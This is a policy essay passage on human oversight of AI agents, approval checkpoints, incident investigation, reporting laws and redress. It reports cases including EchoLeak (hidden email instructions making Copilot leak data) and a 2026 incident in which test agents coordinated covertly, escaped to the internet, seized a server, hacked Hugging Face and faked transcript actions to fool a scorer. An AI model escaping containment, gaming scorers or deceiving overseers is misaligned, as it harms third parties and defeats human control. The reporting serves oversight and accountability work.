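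Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to high-risk hiring systems from December 2027. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A duty to ensure that people can stop a system suits agents better than a right to have someone reconsider a decision. But Article 14 doesn't specify when during a run a person should step in.

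Both laws depend on a reviewer noticing when the system is wrong. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored a simulated flight. Those with a mostly reliable computer aid missed more events than those without one, and some followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Reviewers who do overrule a system often choose the wrong cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

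Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame from the officials who chose the algorithms to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. His demand for evidence applies equally to agents, although his own evidence concerns predictions, and a person may still catch an absurd mistake that statistics on average performance would miss.

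### Four places to put the reviewer

A promise of human review means little unless it specifies when the review happens. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly identified the tools the agents act through. Only 6 clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, while 40 described something like a checkpoint but left its timing or scope vague. One person coded the documents, the sample wasn't random, and some of the systems may have unpublished controls.

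The natural place to review a predictive model's output is between the score and the decision. Reviewers can step in at several points during an agent's run, and they catch different mistakes at each.

A manager can review the task, the permissions or the agent's plan before the run. This takes one decision per run, and little is lost if the manager rejects a plan, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. But the plan can't include a court report that the agent will only find at step 5. A plan to "look applicants up online and write with any questions" also sounds reasonable, but an agent following it could write to an applicant's current employer.

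If the agent has to ask before selected actions, the recruiter can see the actual letter and its address before it is sent. This is the best point at which to stop an irreversible action whose details nobody knew at the start. Approval fails as a safeguard if the employer selects the wrong actions or the request leaves out what matters. A recruiter who sees only "Send follow-up about work history?" will probably approve it. Shi and DiFranzo argue that checkpoints should depend on what an action means, since asking about every click would defeat the purpose of delegating. They want the request to show the proposed change, the affected records and any uncertainty.

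A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it. The agent then doesn't have to wait for approval, and the person may notice a mistake that builds up over several steps. But if the agent takes 40 actions in two minutes, the person has only three seconds to check each one, and can stop only the actions the agent hasn't yet taken.

Review afterwards suits actions that staff can still reverse, but it cannot retract a letter that has already been sent. It is the only one of the four that can reveal a pattern, such as repeated rejections of people with foreign qualifications, because no single approval request would show it.

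An employer can combine these controls. For example, the manager could approve the agent's permissions, a recruiter could approve any message to an unfamiliar address, and somebody could check a sample of rejections every week.

### How much people would have to approve

Suppose a staffing agency runs the recruiting agent 200 times a day, and the agent takes 40 actions in each run. All figures in the table are illustrative.

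| What a person approves | Approvals a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8,000 | 30 seconds | 66.7 |
| The 5% that nobody can undo | 400 | 30 seconds | 3.3 |
| The same 5%, with time to read the CV | 400 | 5 minutes | 33.3 |
| The plan for each run | 200 | 3 minutes | 10.0 |

Approving every action would keep more than eight people busy all day. Approving only the irreversible ones would take one person less than half a day, but 30 seconds per action isn't long enough to judge whether a rejection is fair.

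The saving also depends on classifying actions correctly. Suppose the sorting software correctly flags 90% of the 400 irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the other 7,600. The reviewer then receives 360 + 152 = 512 requests a day, which take her about 4.3 hours at 30 seconds each, and 40 irreversible actions go ahead without review. The 152 false alarms take only about an hour and a quarter, but extra requests can also make her less attentive to the important ones, which is a reason not to flag every doubtful case.

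### What happens when people approve agents' actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show this, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve those too.

Anthropic also reports an experiment that directly tested whether people pay attention to permission requests. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the coding agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

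A classifier that automatically checked each action before it happened blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The testers might have paid more attention, however, if the classifier had left them only a few requests to review.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But the gap is large, and the agency's reviewer would face 400 requests a day. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation tires people out and doesn't make them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

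Users do reject plans more often, at 39% of those Claude Code proposes. They might be reading plans more carefully, but it is equally possible that they often want the work done differently, which has little to do with whether the plan is dangerous.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This can work for code that the user can restore from an earlier version, but a recruiter who intervenes after a rejection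 has gone out can't stop the applicant from receiving it.

The coding tool Cursor also uses a classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends its reason to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations. These figures don't measure how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

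A classifier that checks an agent should use different evidence than the agent did. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker with the same model and information may miss the same errors as the agent. For example, if both use the court report about the wrong woman, the checker may fail to catch the agent's mistake.

None of these figures measures how well recruiters would do, but an employer could test this by occasionally putting a fake request among the real ones and counting how many recruiters refuse it. The fake could be a letter to an invented applicant's current employer that the mail system will never send. Green wants this kind of evidence before anyone relies on human oversight.

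### Singapore's framework

If reviewers miss many of the dangerous requests, it helps to limit the dangerous actions an agent can take. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents, starts with such limits. IMDA, the country's digital and media regulator, published it in January and revised it in May. The framework is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

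IMDA wants companies to limit both what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and how freely it decides what to do. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and it should follow a fixed procedure where one exists. Companies also need a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

The framework treats permissions as delegated authority. They should normally expire after a set time or when the session ends, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the company should record each delegation.

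That rule of thumb would stop a junior manager's agent from opening salary files that the manager can't open. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending the letter to an applicant's current employer, because the manager can write to anyone. The stricter rule, that the agent gets only the access its task requires, would prevent the letter if the hiring company let the agent write only to applicants' own addresses.

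IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others the user chooses. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

IMDA gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action. This is correct, but requiring approval for every message is awkward when an agent spends much of its time writing to people. If 10 of the 40 actions in each run are messages, the agency would have to approve 2,000 a day, which would take almost 17 hours at 30 seconds each. The agency could instead let the agent send standard messages to applicants without approval, and require approval for messages that have unusual content or go to any other address.

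The framework also calls for companies to monitor the people who approve an agent's actions. A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that these reviewers have stopped reading the requests. Both warnings are useful but ambiguous, since a good agent also needs few overrides and reviewers can wait before approving a request they haven't read. Fake requests would test their attention more directly.

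One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can match approval to risk. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
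| 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

When designing approvals, a company can easily forget the option in the bottom row, which is not to delegate an action at all. The top row shows how hard it is to classify actions. Dayos considers access requests fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access, but if the agent gave it to the wrong person, she may have copied the files long before the next review. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

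Another case study concerns X0PA, which sells recruitment agents. Its customers' recruiters approve steps such as shortlisting and final selection. They see the reasons for each ranking and learn about the agents' typical failures, such as misreading an unusual career path. This gives them a better basis for judging applicants than a score alone. But like Canada's rule on final decisions, these approvals don't cover messages the agent sends during the process.

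### Who answers for the delegation

Under IMDA's illustrative division of responsibilities, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and set limits on their access to data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. This assigns responsibility for the main choices to the people with the power to make them. If the leaders gave the recruiting agent an unrestricted mailbox, the recruiter who missed one bad letter among 400 requests shouldn't be the only person who has to explain it.

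IMDA also wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A link to another agent doesn't make anyone accountable, and a department can answer for an agent only through a person who represents it. For each agent, the employer should therefore name a person with the power to change its permissions and switch it off.

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, want the law to focus more on who delegated authority to the system and less on whether a person is involved in the process. An organisation that chooses to let an agent act without prior review would take on duties by doing so. They consider oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. A recruiter with 30 seconds and a one-line summary lacks both the time and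 the information.

### Knight Capital

Financial firms have let software act at high speed for much longer than employers have. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened when one firm couldn't stop its software.

Knight Capital, a large American stock broker, used a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In July 2012 the firm installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, because in 2005 the firm had moved the code that counted completed trades. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

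When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function. The server kept sending orders for them, and in about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

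Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions grow on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, produced no automatic alerts and couldn't block orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old function then started on those servers too.

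Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the SEC's market access rule, which was adopted in 2010 and applied from July 2011. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken, for instance because of their price, size or duplication. Brokers must also describe these controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

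Knight had reviewed its controls, but mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. The firm didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In his certificate, the chief executive stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake he didn't notice. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty and required an independent consultant to review the firm's controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

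The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more specific. As adopted, they require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, and their monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it on again. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

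### Which trading controls suit other agents

Limits on speed and volume would transfer easily. The most damage a faulty agent can do depends on how fast it can act and how long people take to stop it. If the staffing agency's mail system lets the agent send at most 60 rejections an hour and staff need 45 minutes to stop it, a fault can produce at most 45 wrong rejections. Checks that compare a system's outputs with its inputs would transfer just as easily. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The agency could block any rejection that doesn't match an open application or that repeats an earlier rejection of the same application.

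A stop function transfers too, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The agency could cut off the agent's access to the mailbox and calendar, and it should decide beforehand who may do this and what signs would justify it. Someone also needs a list of unfinished tasks, because stopping an agent can leave work half done. For example, the agent may have cancelled an applicant's interview but not yet booked the new one.

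Having a named officer sign for the controls gives a regulator someone to question. The signature doesn't make the controls work, as Knight's certificate shows. An employer could ask the officer to confirm specific facts, such as that she has tested the stop function this year.

Other trading controls depend on orders being narrow and numerical. An order has a price and a quantity, so a program can recognise one that is a thousand times too large. A letter to an applicant's current employer is one message of ordinary length, so it would pass any limit on volume. The length of the coding agent's commands is no guide to their effect either, since a single line can delete one test file or a whole database. For these agents, limits on whom they can contact and which systems they can reach matter more than limits on quantity.

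A trading firm can also set a firm-wide limit more easily because its losses are measured in money. Knight could have decided how much it was prepared to lose and blocked orders beyond that point. An employer has no comparable unit for adding up unfair rejections, intrusive questions and disclosures to strangers. Knight also bore most of its loss itself, whereas most of the harm falls on applicants when an employer's agent wrongly rejects them.

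Finally, orders reach an American stock exchange through a broker that the SEC can inspect, and the market access rule treats that broker as a gatekeeper. The coding agent needed only a forgotten key to reach the logistics company's database, without going through any regulated firm.

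## Investigating an incident

Suppose a letter from the recruiting agent gets past every limit and approval, and the applicant's current employer phones to ask what it means. The hiring employer now has to contain the damage and find out what happened. The steps are the same as for the CV-scoring model, but the work is different:

| Step | CV-scoring model | Recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | Stop using the scores | Cut off the mailbox and calendar |
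| Preserve evidence | Save the model version, CVs and scores | Also save instructions, notes, search results and messages |
| Notify | Tell the affected applicants once a comparison has identified them | Tell the applicant the same day |
| Reconstruct events | Score the old CVs again | Piece the run together from several companies' logs |
| Find causes | Compare groups of applicants | Repeat the run with one thing changed |
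| Publish | Report the size of the error | Report what the agent did and why nobody stopped it |
| Correct | Fix the model and reconsider past rejections | Change permissions, delete bad notes, write to everyone who got the letter |

A fault in the CV-scoring model may never look like an incident. If the model scores applicants with career breaks too low, a parent rejected for that reason looks like any other rejected applicant, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares a few hundred cases. The delay harms applicants, but the employer can still rescore the old CVs.

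A single run of the agent can be the whole incident. Anyone who reads the letter can see that something went wrong, but the web page that prompted it may change tomorrow. (The investigator should still search other runs, since the same cause may have produced letters that nobody complained about.)

Some of the steps conflict. Restarting the agent stops it quickly but may erase its notes, whereas cutting off its access to the mailbox stops the letters and preserves the notes. A hasty repair can also destroy evidence, so Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. Notifying the applicant can't wait for a full explanation, because she may be able to save her job if she hears about the letter today.

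### Finding the causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for finding the causes of agent incidents, modelled on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They sort possible causes into three classes, which could apply to the letter like this:

| Class | What it covers | Possible cause of the letter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | The provider's instructions tell the agent to verify every work history | Instructions, change logs |
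| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information the agent received | The mailbox accepts any address; the search returned a report about another woman | The manager's request, search results, permissions |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | The agent overlooked a different date of birth | Written reasoning, actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do. They expect most incidents to have causes in more than one class, with each class pointing to a repair that a different party could make. The provider could rewrite its instructions, for example, and the employer could restrict the mailbox.

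Investigators need three kinds of information to test these explanations: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. Because much of this is private, Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks. The report would include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and a description of each tool and what it lets the agent do. Companies would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, a history of changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. In a severe case, companies should also let investigators rerun the same version of the system.

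Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Those two errors would probably need different fixes, and the assistant's logged reasoning might show which one occurred. The example shows what investigators can't determine without logs, but it doesn't test how well they would do with them.

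Ezell and colleagues' three classes also have no obvious place for a manager who saw a warning and let the agent carry on. The aviation scheme they cite, by contrast, treats poor supervision and organisational decisions as separate levels.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That gap matters for the incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR published a 91-page one written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two.

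These are the main dates, mostly from the report by OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test; they advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal server; they replace it and testing resumes |
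| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
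| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous system had carried it out but not which model the system used. By then, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had closed the entry points, replaced the affected credentials, reported the attack to law enforcement and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events.

The two companies identified the agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the stored files during the clean-up without saving copies, the link would have been harder to establish.

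OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to the right test and noticed the message board, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp its significance.

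### What the outside investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 700 of them later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

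The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database, and its August report still describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. But they wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in an unintended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have just submitted their answers.

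The right fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI could hide the solutions better if the agents were looking for them, but this would have helped little if they were trying to fool a scorer. In that case, removing the impossible tasks would have been more useful. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and both reports treat these tasks as a cause.

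A smaller discrepancy is in the number of Hugging Face credentials that one agent found on 10 July. METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14, although the reports agree on the time almost to the minute. They may be counting different things. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary, agents were to use only one specified weakness in each target and would fail if they used another.

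The reports agree on most other points, but they aren't independent, because METR's data came from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own report.

### What they could and couldn't see

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had at first given them only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided a much broader set after they pointed out the limits of the first.

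OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using message boards since May and attacked OpenAI's own systems again on 19 July. The agreement did not cover several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR could state whether any removal affected its conclusions. OpenAI allowed the report to include 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100.

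METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. It stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its wording and redactions. A regulator that could compel access wouldn't have this worry because it wouldn't need an invitation.

OpenAI had sensibly locked away the main model after the incident to contain it, but this meant METR couldn't run it again to test explanations. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked to test whether they could deceive the scorer. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out having missed more convincing ones.

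Many transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. One described an agent's malicious change to a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was deceptive.

The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an openly available model running on its own computers, and it advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

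### Causes in the organisation

Ezell and colleagues' classes fit much of the incident. OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some situations, which is a system factor. The context included impossible tasks, large budgets and thousands of agents running at once. The mistaken belief about the scorer would count as an error of understanding.

OpenAI also has some experimental evidence on system factors. In a test it built afterwards, adding the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

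But someone decided on 27 June that the test could continue, and someone approved its restart on 7 July. An investigation that lists only the agents' mistakes would miss these decisions. They could also matter in court because, as Keith notes in *Panel* (2026), negligence claims generally require a failure to take reasonable precautions.

OpenAI's corrections do address them. Its monitoring system should now notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. A rule like that might have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but METR hasn't checked it because its agreement didn't cover the safeguards.

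### What the delays cost

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and the delay made the evidence less reliable. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained control of the system that held the board and could have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks this is unlikely but can't rule it out. A copy made on 13 July would have removed most of the doubt.

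The record before 6 July is even less complete. METR reports that replacing the server erased the messages on the earlier board, while OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the new server started empty and the old files still exist. But METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement, so its report contains little about how the behaviour began.

Notification took much longer in an Australian case. OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred. Hugging Face had detected its intruder itself and learned who was responsible nine days after the break-in began.

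The Australian delay could have destroyed evidence, but the dates don't show whether it did. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under a similar limit, a record from 18 June would have been deleted by 18 July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to investigate. The government had its own records of visits to the portal, but OpenAI gave it no warning until September that any needed saving. The weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its warning are the hardest part of the delay to justify, because a short preliminary notice would have been enough for the government to save those records.

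### Duties to report

Laws that require incident reports differ in who must report and what triggers the duty:

| Rule | Who reports | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Usually 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
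| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developer of a frontier model | Certain incidents involving injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes, with faster reports for serious ones | One day for serious crashes in 2023; five after a 2025 amendment |

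Article 73 should start to matter for hiring systems in December 2027, when the other high-risk duties do. The recruiting agent's letter might then fall under it, if disclosing the application broke data protection law. The GDPR may separately require the employer to notify the data protection authority of such a disclosure within 72 hours. The coding agent's deletion of a stranger's database wouldn't fall under Article 73, however much damage it did, because the coding agent isn't a high-risk system.

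California's law has applied since January 2026, but most of its reporting triggers require an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The remaining trigger is a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if the developer designed the test to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not faked transcripts, so a lawyer could argue for a duty to report. But the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and it is debatable whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

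The European and Californian deadlines run from when the company finds out, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Under a 15-day limit of this kind, a notice on 10 September in the Medicare case would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August, and late if it had learned earlier that month. The ten weeks or so before it found out wouldn't have counted. Starting the deadline at the incident would be unfair to companies whose agents do something hard to detect, but the rules could at least require a report to state when the incident happened and which earlier warnings the company had.

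### When the report leaves something out

In 2021 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles promptly, but a prompt report can still mislead. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

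California's motor vehicle department, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

Cruise had video of the whole event, so a rule requiring it to attach the original recording would have made the omission pointless. The equivalent for the recruiting agent would be a copy of the run's log, with the details of people not involved in the incident removed. This helps only if the log shows what the agent did.

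Crashes are also easier to report than most agent incidents. A crash usually leaves a damaged car and someone who knows about it, whereas the coding agent's break-in may look like an ordinary login.

### Whether reporting can scale

A regulator that received every report couldn't investigate each one as METR did. The provider whose customers start 10,000 runs a day would have about 11,000 incidents a year if its agent broke a rule in 0.3% of runs. If someone spent half an hour on each incident, the provider would need about three full-time staff. If three people spent six days on each, it would need about 900 and would also have to pay for the AI analysis.

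Shi and DiFranzo summarise Gailmard and colleagues (2025) as asking how adverse event reporting can keep up as incidents accumulate and unknown kinds of failure appear. A practical answer is to collect a short standard report for every incident and investigate only a few in depth. METR wants something similar from AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The companies would track all incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review the investigations of the worst, with the right to run the models and analyse the training data.

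Short reports save work only if somebody can group them. If one faulty update makes the recruiting agent write to strangers at 500 companies, a regulator needs to recognise 500 reports as one problem. The exact model and system version, which Ezell and colleagues want in every report, would make this fairly easy. Broad categories can merge different problems. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same automated vehicle. One happened after another car braked unexpectedly, and the other after the vehicle misread a stop sign. A database could easily list both as collisions with the same technical cause.

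Choosing which incidents to investigate is harder, because the amount of harm is a poor guide to what an investigation could reveal. The alert of 27 June involved no known harm to anyone outside OpenAI, so a ranking by damage would have put it near the bottom. Properly investigating a small random sample of minor incidents would give some idea of what such a ranking misses.

Incident counts alone don't show whether agents are becoming safer. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing the number of runs, and a company that looks harder for incidents will appear to have more of them. Incident reports should therefore state the number of runs in the same period and how the company looks for incidents.

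## Giving redress and assigning liability

Once an investigation has established what a system did, someone has to correct it, reverse it or compensate the people it harmed. A person harmed by a predictive model usually has a decision to dispute, such as a refused loan. An agent can also harm people who were not the subject of any decision.

### Redress for a predicted decision

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which lawmakers have since reworked, set out the usual steps for redress. A company that used a high-risk system to reject someone would have to tell them, give the main reasons, let them correct wrong personal data, and let them appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In the EU, the GDPR lets people see and correct their data and contest fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers base on high-risk systems.

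Each step of redress depends on the one before. Suppose the CV-scoring model gives an applicant a score of 58 because it misreads a date and sees a two-year gap in her career. She can point out the mistake only if the employer tells her about the gap, rather than just writing that it has chosen other candidates. The employer can then rescore her CV, and the recruiter can read it.

The timing of notice also matters. American employers that want to reject an applicant because of a background-check company's report must first give her a copy. She can then correct the report before the decision, which is much easier than getting a decision reversed.

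### Robodebt

Australia had most of these steps on paper when its government ran Robodebt, which sent welfare recipients debt notices based on averaged income. The scheme took a recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earned nothing and claimed benefits in the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits, although she reported everything correctly.

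Officials had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old, and if they didn't, the system usually billed them. Some letters went to old addresses, and many recipients couldn't tell how the department had calculated the debt.

Appeals corrected individual cases but not the method. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither challenged his rulings in court nor stopped averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a federal court case about one woman's debt.

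Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first Robodebt class action settlement, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid roughly A$751 million. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement for the failures of the Robodebt system*, the government agreed to stop pursuing invalid debts and to pay A$112 million in interest, including legal costs. Shared equally among 400,000 people, that would be A$280 each.

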